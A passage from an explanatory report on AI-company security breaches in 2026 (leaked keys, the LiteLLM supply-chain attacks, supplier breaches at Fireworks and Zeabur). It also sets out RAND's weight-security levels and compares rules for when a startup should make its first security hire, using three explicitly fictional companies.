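- It searched the public code of employees and contributors. It found some of these people by checking who followed a company's account or had its name in their username.
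- It looked for types of key that many scanners don't recognise, such as those for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs.

The smallest company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub and no public projects. Its secret was presumably in somebody's personal code, where a scanner on the company's projects would not have found it. The largest company without a leak had 60 public projects and 28 members. Wiz thinks that company probably manages its secrets well, which would show that leaks are preventable, but it may just have been lucky.

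At a company Wiz doesn't name, a token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Whoever deleted the copy probably thought that this removed the token too. Employees' Weights & Biases keys also exposed the training data for many private models.

Basic habits, such as using a secret scanner and keys that expire, would have prevented most of these leaks. Wiz also recommends requiring new employees to open a separate GitHub work account that doesn't name their employer. An expert would still help find past leaks, because few generalists know that a deleted copy can remain readable.

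Nearly half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no reply, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them. But LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. A company doesn't need an expert to set up a "security@" address and make someone responsible for reading it.

Wiz sells security software, so it benefits when AI companies worry about leaks. Its findings are also not independent of Rami McCarthy's advice that most startups begin with existing staff. McCarthy co-wrote the Wiz report, which recommends his post on staffing.

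The scan also doesn't compare companies that had security staff with companies that didn't. The list includes both Anthropic, which has several security teams, and much younger firms, and Wiz names only a few of those with leaks. Somebody could repeat the scan and check which companies employed security specialists, but 50 companies may be too few. If 30 companies had specialists and 15 didn't, and their leak rates were 55% and 85% respectively, the study would have only about an even chance of distinguishing even that large a difference from luck.

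### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the package through which attackers reached Mercor in March 2026, comes from a startup of the same name. The security company SOCRadar traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when building its software. Attackers had hijacked Trivy and used it to publish two malicious versions of the package. SOCRadar found that the attack began with a credential that someone had replaced but not fully cancelled.

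Running a security scanner is good practice, and few generalists would think of one as a way in for attackers. An expert might have run it where it couldn't access the credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that PyPI, the public library from which people install Python packages, quarantined the bad versions. SOCRadar estimates that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that stolen data from some of the world's biggest organisations had appeared online, and those organisations surely employ security experts.

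LiteLLM then got plenty of expert help. LiteLLM brought in Google's Mandiant to examine how it builds and publishes its software. LiteLLM also hired an outside firm, Veria Labs, to audit its main product, and started paying outsiders for reports of flaws. In October it had a second attack anyway, which Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes:

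1. In May, the company accidentally published a configuration file. It contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents.
2. Staff noticed and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key.
3. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and took a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.
4. On 21 October, the attacker published a version of LiteLLM that steals credentials.
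5. The version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could use.

LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the malicious version, so its signature was valid. Customers who checked the signature would have learned only that the package came from LiteLLM. Many of the downloads may have come from automated systems, so the number of victims is probably much lower than 49,000. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

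Cancelling the key in May would have taken a few minutes and prevented this attack. LiteLLM's staff saw the mistake, which is usually the hard part. The outside experts were auditing the product's code, and such an audit wouldn't normally reveal that an old key to an internal tool still works.

An expert could have limited the damage from the mistake. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes three stolen GitHub tokens between the exposed key and the malicious release. Those tokens might not have been enough to publish it if a second person had to approve each release on a separate device. Oliver Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security, but he may have joined after the mistake in May, since the chief executive and chief technology officer wrote the security announcements after the March attack.

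LiteLLM has since stopped signing releases with a stored key that attackers could steal. But anyone who controls the release system could probably still use it to sign a malicious version.

### Stolen keys at suppliers

Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered the first of its two breaches on 6 October 2026, when it noticed someone misusing its internal credentials. Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group. Greig reported that the second breach, on 24 October, began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* how the trouble spread to three customers.

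Uber took care to share data with Fireworks AI in a separate cloud environment, but an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details there without triggering Uber's alerts. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that state filings had listed nearly 7,900 affected people by mid-November.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area full of records from Cursor's coding agents. Some of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and those credentials led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. The exposed data also included chat transcripts from Notion, which by then had its own security team.

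David advises companies to limit each supplier's key to certain network addresses, send suppliers as little data as possible, and practise cutting a supplier off. An expert is more likely than a generalist to set up the address limits and to write an alert for odd activity from a valid login. Address limits don't help if the thief is working from the supplier's own machines, as in the second Fireworks breach, but sending less data helps wherever the thief is working from.

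Zeabur, a small platform for running other companies' software, made the more basic mistake of using administrator tokens that never expired and leaving them unchanged since January 2024. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports that an attacker used Zeabur's leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million settings belonging to 321,810 accounts. Programs often keep their keys and passwords in such settings. Zeabur had replaced its credentials after another breach in August but missed the administrator tokens. It is closing by the end of 2026, though the breach may not be the only reason.

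AI startups use platforms like Zeabur, though Zeabur isn't an AI company itself. Railway, a similar platform that disclosed a breach the same week, believes the attackers wanted keys to AI providers.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts these cases, along with two described earlier, by the cheapest measure that would probably have stopped or contained each one.

| Failure | What would probably have helped | What it needed |
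| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys in public code, as in the Wiz scan | a scanner and keys that expire | basic habits |
| LiteLLM, October | cancelling the exposed key in May | basic habits |
| Zeabur | a complete list of keys, with expiry dates | basic habits |
| METR, March | spending alerts, and no company keys on personal machines | basic habits |
| Mercor | waiting a few days before installing new packages | basic habits, once somebody knows the advice |
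| LiteLLM, March | keeping the scanner away from publishing credentials | expert design |
| Uber and Cursor, through Fireworks | limits on the supplier's key, and alerts for odd use of it | expert design and detection |
| Fireworks' second breach | better security at its cloud provider | more than one expert could do |

Some of these cases could go in a different row. Mercor, for example, might have avoided the attack by waiting, but it could also have limited what was stolen. The thieves reportedly took Slack information and internal tickets as well as the source code, user database and videos (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). That range suggests that Mercor's systems were poorly separated, and an expert might have separated them better.

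Five of the eight failures were lapses in basic habits. Supporters of using existing staff can fairly say that generalists already know these habits, and supporters of hiring can fairly reply that the generalists didn't follow them. At LiteLLM, for example, someone knew about the exposed key, but the work still didn't get finished. That reply is a reason to give each key an owner and check the owner's work, which either an expert or a conscientious operations manager with a list would be good at.

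The count of public cases also probably includes too few of the failures that needed an expert to detect. Companies and journalists can explain an uncancelled key in a sentence, while a subtle theft may never become known. RAND points out that skilled state-backed intruders often stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A company without an expert is less likely to notice them.

### RAND's five security levels

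The failures described so far all involved mass attacks, criminals after money, or carelessness. Some AI companies also have to worry about attackers who want their model in particular. RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker it identifies. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Security staff |
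| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | single sign-on, least privilege, screen locks, regular updates | basic ability to respond to incidents |
| 2 | professional opportunists | weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive access, outside security reviews | qualified people available at all times |
| 3 | crime syndicates and insiders | access to weights only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence | a larger team with experience of state-grade attackers |
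| 4 | routine operations by leading state groups | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | people who can discover unknown flaws, with power to refuse compromises |
| 5 | the top priorities of the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers | probably help from national security agencies |

To build the scheme, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. The experts helped rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a method scored above 1 for a class, RAND put the defences against it in the security level meant to stop that class. RAND adjusted the levels after further discussion.

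The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the third level's measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND considered the fifth level impossible to reach in 2024.

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as an old copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop. RAND also had frontier models in mind, which are too big to copy quickly, so some of its measures would protect a startup's smaller model less well.

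RAND has since extended the scheme with five matching levels for research insights (Brass-Gershovich et al., 2026). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the fifth level into requirements for data centres. Neither document changes much for a company of 20 people, which has to start with the first two levels.

### Which level a small company can reach

RAND's summary of the levels describes what a security team must be able to do but not how many people it needs, so the estimates below are rough.

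| Staffing | Level it could probably reach | Main obstacle to the next level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing staff with good habits and a named owner | 1, and much of 2 | blind spots, and nobody qualified on call at night |
| The same, with one expert and an outside firm that watches alerts | 2, and parts of 3 | insiders, and too few people to build and test two separate layers |
| A team of about ten specialists with the founders' support | 3, for the most important systems | special hardware, experience with state attackers, and much slower research |

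According to RAND, the most important concern at the second level is to leave no blind spots. Generalists are weakest at this, so one expert probably makes the biggest difference between the first level and the second. Much of the work is applying ordinary measures, such as email security and strong logins, without exception. An expert knows what needs to be covered, which at an AI startup might include a forgotten notebook server, a contractor's account and the key that an overnight training job uses.

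The second level also requires qualified people to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours and one expert works about 40, so full coverage takes at least five people once holidays are included. A startup can only meet this requirement by paying an outside firm for nights and weekends.

Insiders are the biggest gap in what an expert would prevent. RAND's second security level does not cover them, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. One expert can reduce the number of people who can read the model weights and require two people to approve access. But the expert is also an insider, usually with wide access, and a company with one security specialist has nobody qualified to check that person's work.

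Anthropic aims for protections close to the third level and needs several security teams to provide them. A startup has far fewer systems to protect, so ten people might be enough, but one person wouldn't be.

Better security can be worthwhile even if it falls short of a given security level. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, argues that it can force even a state to spend more, risk getting caught and take months longer. If a startup replaces its model every six months, a thief who needs an extra four months will get one that is nearly out of date. Delay does less to protect customers' data, because a stolen identity document doesn't go out of date so quickly.

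### Automated attacks

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that an attack takes people, time and money, and AI is reducing how much of each is needed. Brockman sees the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as an early look at what typical attackers will be able to do within months. Criminals are already automating cruder attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that the campaign took ten days and that victims paid for most of it.

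At that speed, attackers don't need to choose their targets, so an unknown startup is about as likely to be hit as a famous one with the same weakness. LiteLLM's key was exposed for five months before an attacker used it, and companies can't count on having that long in future.

Faster attacks strengthen the case for automatic protection more than the case for hiring an expert. A six-hour attack that starts on Friday night is over before a security engineer comes to work on Monday. Keys that expire, spending caps and automatic updates work all weekend. An expert might set these up better and notice which systems lack them, but a generalist can switch most of them on.

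Expert help doesn't prevent every breach. In early November, WorkOS, which uses Latacora's shared security team, disclosed a hack (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). One case is weak evidence of how well such help works, since nobody knows how many attacks Latacora has prevented.

### Companies with the most to gain from an expert

The threat argument is strongest for companies whose security failures spread to others, such as suppliers that hold customers' keys, like Fireworks, and companies whose software runs inside other organisations, like LiteLLM. Criminals can reach thousands of victims through one such company, so they have reason to spend weeks attacking it. The best protection is often a design decision, such as limiting which systems can publish a release or what a stolen customer key can access. Those decisions are hard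 to reverse, and generalists are likely to miss some of them.

Companies that handle a large lab's secrets or unreleased models are in a similar position. Attackers who target the lab, including corporate spies and perhaps states, have reason to target them too. One expert can't hold off a state, but could keep most of the lab's material away from staff who don't need it and might notice a theft in time to warn the lab. One hire can't provide protection at RAND's third level, so if the lab wants that, the company should refuse the material or work on the lab's own systems.

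A company that trains valuable private weights should also hire a security expert early. This reason mostly doesn't apply if the company plans to publish the weights, because, as RAND notes, there is no point in securing copies of a model that anyone can download. The company still has to protect its release system and its customers' data.

It is harder to say whether a company needs an expert to protect large collections of personal data. Mercor's interview videos and identity documents were attractive to extortionists, but a company can often reduce this risk by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. If it can't, it needs someone who knows how to separate the data from everything else.

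Security threats are a weak reason to hire an expert at a company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model and stores little data about its users. Such a company mainly faces automated attacks and opportunists, and its most likely failures are a leaked key or an unpatched server. It would gain more from an operations manager who checks every key each month, plus a few hours of outside review, than from a full-time expert.

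## When to make the first security hire

Published advice on when to hire a first security person ranges from 15 engineers to 500 employees. Some authors give a number, which is easy to check but doesn't account for what the company does. Others tell founders to watch how much security work is piling up, which is closer to the real problem but takes more judgement.

### Rules based on size

Michael Graham worked on security at Evernote and Zynga before becoming a security manager at the file-storage company Box. In First Round Review's *How Early-Stage Startups Can Enlist The Right Amount of Security*, he recommends that the first full-time security employee start when a company has between 30 and 100 people. He gets there by looking at what changes as a company grows:

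- With fewer than 10 people, probably nobody is targeting the company. It needs strong logins and a sensible cloud set-up, which takes about a day.
- With 10 to 19, one person should be responsible for security alongside another job. This is usually the CTO.
- With 20 to 49, the company holds data that attracts people who want to attack its customers. It is also hiring engineers who can write code but may not know how to design a secure system. Graham thinks many companies get through this stage only by luck.
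- At 50, the company should hire someone if it hasn't already. Founders often give the few non-engineering posts to legal or HR instead, and then hire no security person until they have 200 or 300 people.

Graham puts the first security hire near 30 for companies that customers have to trust, such as one that stores tax documents, and says others can wait until 100. He estimates that a person hired six months too late starts with one to two years of security debt. He admits that as a security professional he would like everyone to hire early, and says he made the range wide partly to correct for that. The interview is also old, probably from about 2016, since it describes a 15-year career that began around the time of the 2001 Code Red worm.

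Investors tend to time the first security hire by revenue or funding. Georgian's *Hiring Your First Security Leader* suggests considering a security leader after the Series A, a startup's first large round of venture funding. Georgian expects a company to be looking seriously by the next round, or at $5 million to $10 million in revenue. Georgian invests in software companies, and a breach at one of them could cost Georgian far more than a security leader's salary.

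Iomergent, a firm that sells fractional CISO services, suggests the latest date for a full-time hire. Its *Startups & Early-Stage Companies* recommends starting with a fractional CISO and hiring a full-time security person when the company has 300 to 500 people or annual revenue of $75 million to $200 million. Iomergent argues that engineers can do the technical work but lack the time and context to decide what matters most. That may be true, but Iomergent has a financial interest in this advice, since a client who follows it could need a fractional CISO for years.

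### Rules based on the work

McCarthy credits Graham with being brave enough to give a number, but thinks headcount leaves out too much. On ramimac.me, he makes the same objection to using a SOC 2, a Series B or $1 million in revenue as the trigger for hiring, because each is only one of many factors. His own rule is to hire when security is "an unavoidable distraction from scaling your business".

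Here "distraction" means a founder or CTO is losing a meaningful amount of time to security, and "unavoidable" means delegating the work to existing staff no longer helps. McCarthy doesn't count fear as a reason to hire. If founders are worried but don't know what to do, he would have them ask an expert they know whether the danger is real before advertising a job.

McCarthy works in security too, but his rule tells many founders to wait, so it isn't obviously self-serving. Its weakness is that two founders who each lose a day a week to security could disagree about whether this is a distraction or part of the job. It also isn't fully independent of Graham's rule, since Graham commented on a draft.

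Gupta offers a checklist that leaves less room for argument. He lists five triggers:

1. The company gets more than two or three security questionnaires a quarter.
2. It has a SOC 2 to maintain, which can take 10–20% of the CTO's time.
3. Security incidents and reports arrive regularly.
4. It is selling to regulated industries.
5. It has more than 15 to 20 engineers, so colleagues can no longer rely on informal habits and code review.

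Gupta considers it time to hire when a company meets two of the triggers, and overdue when it meets three. He bases these thresholds on his own experience with software companies and doesn't explain why each trigger should count equally.

His website also contradicts the fifth one. *Security Leadership in SaaS*, dated August 2026, rejects headcount and revenue as guides and tells founders to hire when security work changes from a series of projects to a queue that nobody can clear. Projects such as setting up single sign-on end, but questionnaires, audit requests and vulnerability reports keep coming, and an engineering manager with a product to ship eventually falls behind.

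*The Founder CISO Problem*, another article on the site, offers a five-minute test for a founder who handles security. The founder lists the last ten security tasks they did and counts how many had a deadline set by somebody outside the company. If nine or ten did, they should already have handed the job over. The main benefit of having a founder in charge is that they can make a decision such as "no permanent keys" stick in one conversation, while a new security lead may need two quarters to build the same credibility. But those decisions have no deadline, so a founder busy with a questionnaire due on Friday puts them off, and the company loses that benefit.

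Jason Chan of Bessemer Venture Partners doesn't believe in a benchmark based on company stage or revenue either. He asks whether founders would feel comfortable answering a customer's security question. This test requires no calculation, but an overconfident founder will pass it.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Gupta and Graham differ partly because Gupta counts engineers and Graham counts all staff. If half of a company's staff are engineers, Gupta's threshold of 15 to 20 engineers means a total staff of 30 to 40, near the low end of Graham's range.

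Authors also have different jobs in mind. In *Hiring a Chief Information Security Officer* (2023), Curran and de la Garza of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz say a company needs a CISO when it is losing large deals over security or preparing to go public. By then, many companies already have a security leader within engineering who has built a team. Founders who mistake this for advice about a first security hire could wait years too long.

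Iomergent's figures depend on who counts as the first security person. *Do I Need a CISO?* puts that person at around 50 to 100 employees, or when the company pursues its first large business customers, and a full-time CISO at more than 500. The 50 to 100 figure is consistent with Iomergent's figure of 300 to 500 only if the first security person may be a part-time adviser. The 300 to 500 figure therefore partly reflects an assumption that the company has already been buying security help. A company of 200 people with neither an adviser nor a security employee isn't following Iomergent's advice.

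The revenue figures are harder to reconcile, because Iomergent's are 15 to 20 times Georgian's even though both firms are writing about companies that sell software to businesses. The gap is even more surprising because Georgian's "security leader" is a more senior role than Iomergent's "first full-time security person". The most likely explanation is that Georgian wants its investments protected, while Iomergent sells an alternative to hiring.

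Advice on timing also goes out of date. Chan remembers when companies hired nobody for security until they had a couple of hundred people, and says this has changed. Iomergent's *Does My Startup Need a CISO?* (2026) argues that AI companies now expect to sell to large customers within months of starting, so they can no longer put off security until they have proved the product. AI tools also make headcount rules less reliable, because ten engineers can now write as much code as a much larger team did when Graham chose his range.

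None of these sources compares companies that hired early with companies that hired late. The numbers are based on what experienced people have seen, and are influenced by what those people sell or invest in.

### What AI companies did

OpenAI started in 2015, and Matt Knight joined in 2020 as its "first-ever security hire", according to Storyboard18 (2026), while the company was still a small research lab preparing to release GPT-3 and a service through which outsiders could use it. The timing suggests that OpenAI hired for security when it was about to have customers. But TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026) describes Ari Herbert-Voss, who later founded a security company, as OpenAI's first security hire. The two men may have done different kinds of security work, and people have an incentive to claim they were a company's first security hire.

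Anthropic, founded in 2021, still relied on DasSarma in her shared role in 2022. Jason Clinton joined from Google as its first CISO in April 2023, according to his Databricks speaker biography. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (2023) reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 that year. If it grew at a steady rate, it had roughly 120 people when he joined. That is a little above Graham's range, but Clinton was an executive and may not have been the first person to work on security full-time.

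Fortune (2025) reported that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, announced 29 employees when it launched in February 2025, at least seven of whom had worked at OpenAI. By December it was advertising for an engineer to run its security infrastructure (*Infrastructure Engineer, Security*, 2025). The advertisement doesn't describe the job as a first hire, so the company may have employed someone in security earlier.

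Apollo Research, founded in 2023, shows the steps more clearly. In early 2026 it had a fractional CISO who handled certification, threat models and relations with AI labs, while its engineers were responsible for secure software. It advertised a post under the chief operating officer, at £70,000 to £105,000, for someone to manage laptops, accounts and security tools (*Security Operations Engineer*). By 11 March it was advertising a much more senior job, at £130,000 to £200,000, for a first full-time security hire who would report to the chief executive (Joping, 2026, *Apollo Research is hiring our first Senior Security Engineer*).

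The new person would take over contact with the labs' security teams and decide what security Apollo needed. Apollo kept its fractional CISO, whom Apollo Research's *Principal Security Engineer* lists as a close colleague for the new hire. By late August, Apollo was recruiting an engineer for a security team of three, having had no dedicated security employee about six months earlier.

Prime Intellect was still advertising for its first dedicated security hire when it had raised $150 million in total and customers were already running their own code on its systems. The advertisement has been up for more than six months, and a job board still listed Apollo's senior post as open after three months. Job boards can be slow to remove filled posts, but both cases fit McCarthy's warning that hiring takes time.

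These histories don't show that the companies hired at the right time. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known because their models succeeded, and a lab that failed after an early theft would be much harder to find. OpenAI's five-year wait may have been sensible when few people wanted to steal a language model, or OpenAI may have had the luck that Graham describes. That wait is a poor guide for a company starting in 2026, when automated attackers can find a weak system within hours. The newer labs also have an unusual amount of money and employ people who learned their habits at larger labs.

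### Three invented companies

Applying the rules to particular companies shows where they disagree. These three are fictional:

- **The writing company** has 15 people, including eight engineers. It sells a writing tool built on someone else's model and earns $1.5 million a year. It gets one security questionnaire a quarter and has no SOC 2.
- **The testing company** has 25 people, including 14 engineers. It tests unreleased models for two labs, which pay it $5 million of its $6 million annual revenue. Each lab reviews its security every quarter. It has a SOC 2, and its CTO spends 12 hours a week on security.
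- **The training company** has 60 people, including 35 engineers. It trains its own models and keeps the weights private. It has raised a Series A but earns only $2 million a year. It gets five questionnaires a quarter, has a SOC 2 and deals with security alerts most days.

Adding up the hours employees spend on security is a good start, but the total can overstate how much a hire would help. If ten employees each spend three hours a week, the total is 30 hours, or three quarters of a 40-hour job. A hire wouldn't free all 30, because engineers would still have to fix flaws in their own code.

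| Hours a week | Writing company | Testing company | Training company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing flaws and dealing with alerts | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Laptops, accounts, joining and leaving | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Questions from customers and partners | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Audit evidence and policies | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Deciding and checking who can reach models and data | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents, practice and planning | 1 | 3 | 8 |
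| Total | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| Total without fixing flaws and dealing with alerts | 6 | 29 | 49 |

Most of these hours are guesses. The questionnaires take 14 hours each, the middle of Gupta's estimate, and the testing company spends another four hours a week talking to the labs. The audit hours for the two larger companies also follow Gupta. They are close to the figure from Vanta, which sells compliance software and reports that organisations spend 11 working weeks on compliance, or about eight and a half hours a week when spread over a year.

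If a security hire took over all the work except the first row, the writing company's hire would have less than one day of work a week, and the testing company's hire would have nearly three quarters of a full-time job. The training company already has more work than one person can do, which fits Gupta's advice to consider a second security hire at 30 to 40 engineers.

### Comparing the costs

The table below assumes that existing staff cost $100 an hour, or $4,000 for a 40-hour week, and that a security engineer costs $250,000 a year. The training company may have to pay more because it competes with other labs for people who can secure training clusters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Software Engineer Security* (2026) offers $350,000 to $475,000, so the table uses about the middle of that range for the training company.

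| Per year | Writing company | Testing company | Training company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time now spent on security | $52,000 | $182,000 | $338,000 |
| Staff time a hire would free | $31,000 | $151,000 | $208,000 |
| Cost of the hire | $250,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Net cost of hiring | $219,000 | $99,000 | $202,000 |
| Likely loss from a serious breach | $300,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
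| Reduction in yearly risk needed to break even | 73 percentage points | 2 points | 4 points |

No hire would save enough time to pay for itself on that basis alone. The testing company's hire would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of losing both contracts by just two percentage points, which seems achievable. The writing company's hire would barely cover its cost even if it prevented a breach that was otherwise very likely. Graham similarly says a company should never spend more on security than it could lose.

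A much cheaper option for the writing company is a yearly penetration test, AI code review and 20 hours of an adviser's time, which would cost about $22,000 at the prices quoted earlier.

The training company's result depends heavily on two of the guesses. A good engineer at $250,000 would lower the net cost to $42,000 and the break-even point to less than one percentage point. But if the company replaces its models every few months, stolen weights may cost it far less than $5 million.

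### What the founders have to keep

A security hire can't take over every security decision, whatever the company's size. *The Founder CISO Problem* leaves three with founders permanently: which security promises the company makes, which risks it accepts, and when to spend money on security before customers demand it. Each affects the whole business, and a new employee has little standing to make them alone.

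At the writing company, the founders decide whether to promise a bank that they will delete its documents within 30 days. At the testing company, they decide whether to accept a model from a lab that wants protection they can't provide. At the training company, they decide whether to publish the weights, and whether to delay a training run for two weeks while someone separates the cluster's permissions. Hiring a security lead won't solve the problem if none of the founders has time for these decisions.

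The founders also have to explain why the systems work the way they do. Otherwise, a new security lead may spend months reopening settled questions. *The Founder CISO Problem* recommends writing about three pages on how logins work, what the company has promised and who owns the accounts that programs use. It also recommends that the founder be in the room to support the lead's first two big decisions.

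### Where the rules disagree

For the ten-task test, suppose that outsiders set the deadline for four of the last ten security tasks at the writing company and nine at each of the others. Suppose also that only the writing company's founders would be comfortable answering a customer's questions. The rules then give these answers:

| Rule | Writing company | Testing company | Training company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
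| Graham: 30 to 100 employees | wait | hire at about 30 | hire |
| Georgian: $5–10 million in revenue, or Series B | wait | hire | start thinking about it |
| Iomergent: 300 to 500 employees | wait | wait | wait |
| Gupta: two of five triggers | wait (none) | wait (one) | overdue (four) |
| A queue nobody can clear | wait | hire | hire |
| McCarthy: an unavoidable distraction | wait | hire | hire |
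| The last ten tasks | wait | hand over | hand over |
| Chan's question | wait | consider hiring | consider hiring |

Under all of these rules, the writing company should wait to make its first security hire, and under most of them the training company should hire. The exceptions are Georgian's and Iomergent's. Georgian's rule is based on revenue, but a lab may have valuable weights long before it has revenue. Iomergent's assumes a fractional CISO, who wouldn't have time for 49 hours of work a week.

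The testing company is the hard case. It meets only one trigger on Gupta's checklist, the SOC 2, because 14 engineers and two security reviews a quarter are too few to count as triggers. Hiring two more engineers could change the answer, although the company's security work would hardly change. Counting questionnaires also gives a lab that could put the company out of business the same weight as any other customer. The rules based on workload do better here because they count the 12 hours a week that the CTO loses to security work.

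Graham's answer is closer to "hire" than it looks. If the testing company doubles in size every year, it will reach 30 people in about three months. Finding a candidate and waiting out their notice period could take six months, so to have someone in place at 30 people, the company should have started looking when it had about 21.

Workload rules can also mislead, because they count only the work that somebody has noticed. If nobody at the training company looked for old copies of the weights or checked who could read them, its security workload would appear to fall from 65 hours a week to 45. Neglecting its most valuable asset would make the company seem less in need of an expert. One of McCarthy's warning signs, a first penetration test that turns up a long list of problems, shows that a company has more security work than its staff thought. A founder who plans to rely on a workload rule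 should therefore pay for an outside review first.

### What would change the answer

For the writing company, the customers matter most. Suppose it starts selling to banks, gets six security questionnaires a quarter and needs a SOC 2 report. Its security work doubles to about 20 hours a week, and it meets three of Gupta's triggers even though it still has 15 people. But nearly all the new work is paperwork, so an operations manager with a fractional CISO could probably handle it for less than a full-time engineer would cost.

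Whether the testing company should hire now depends on where it handles the labs' material. If it runs all its tests on the labs' own systems, it might need three hours a week instead of ten to manage access, and three instead of six to answer the labs' questions. A hire would then have 19 hours of work a week, so a part-time lead with an adviser could be enough. If it copies unreleased models or their answers onto its own machines, it should start recruiting now. Apollo Research, which does similar work, gave the trust of its partner labs as a main reason for creating its first security role.

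If the training company published its weights, it would have much less to lose from theft, and the work of controlling access might fall from 20 hours a week to eight. A security hire would still have 37 hours of work a week, almost a full-time job, because the company has customers' data, a cluster and 35 engineers to look after. The company would probably still need to hire someone, but a generalist at $250,000 might do instead of a specialist at $410,000.

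All of these calculations assume that existing staff do the work well. If the testing company's engineers spend ten hours a week managing access but miss a shared account with access to everything, the labs' models are still exposed. The more a founder doubts that the team would notice such a mistake, the earlier the company should hire. Even so, it shouldn't settle for the first available candidate. Holloway considers an unfilled position better than the wrong hire, and the company can pay an adviser while it keeps looking.
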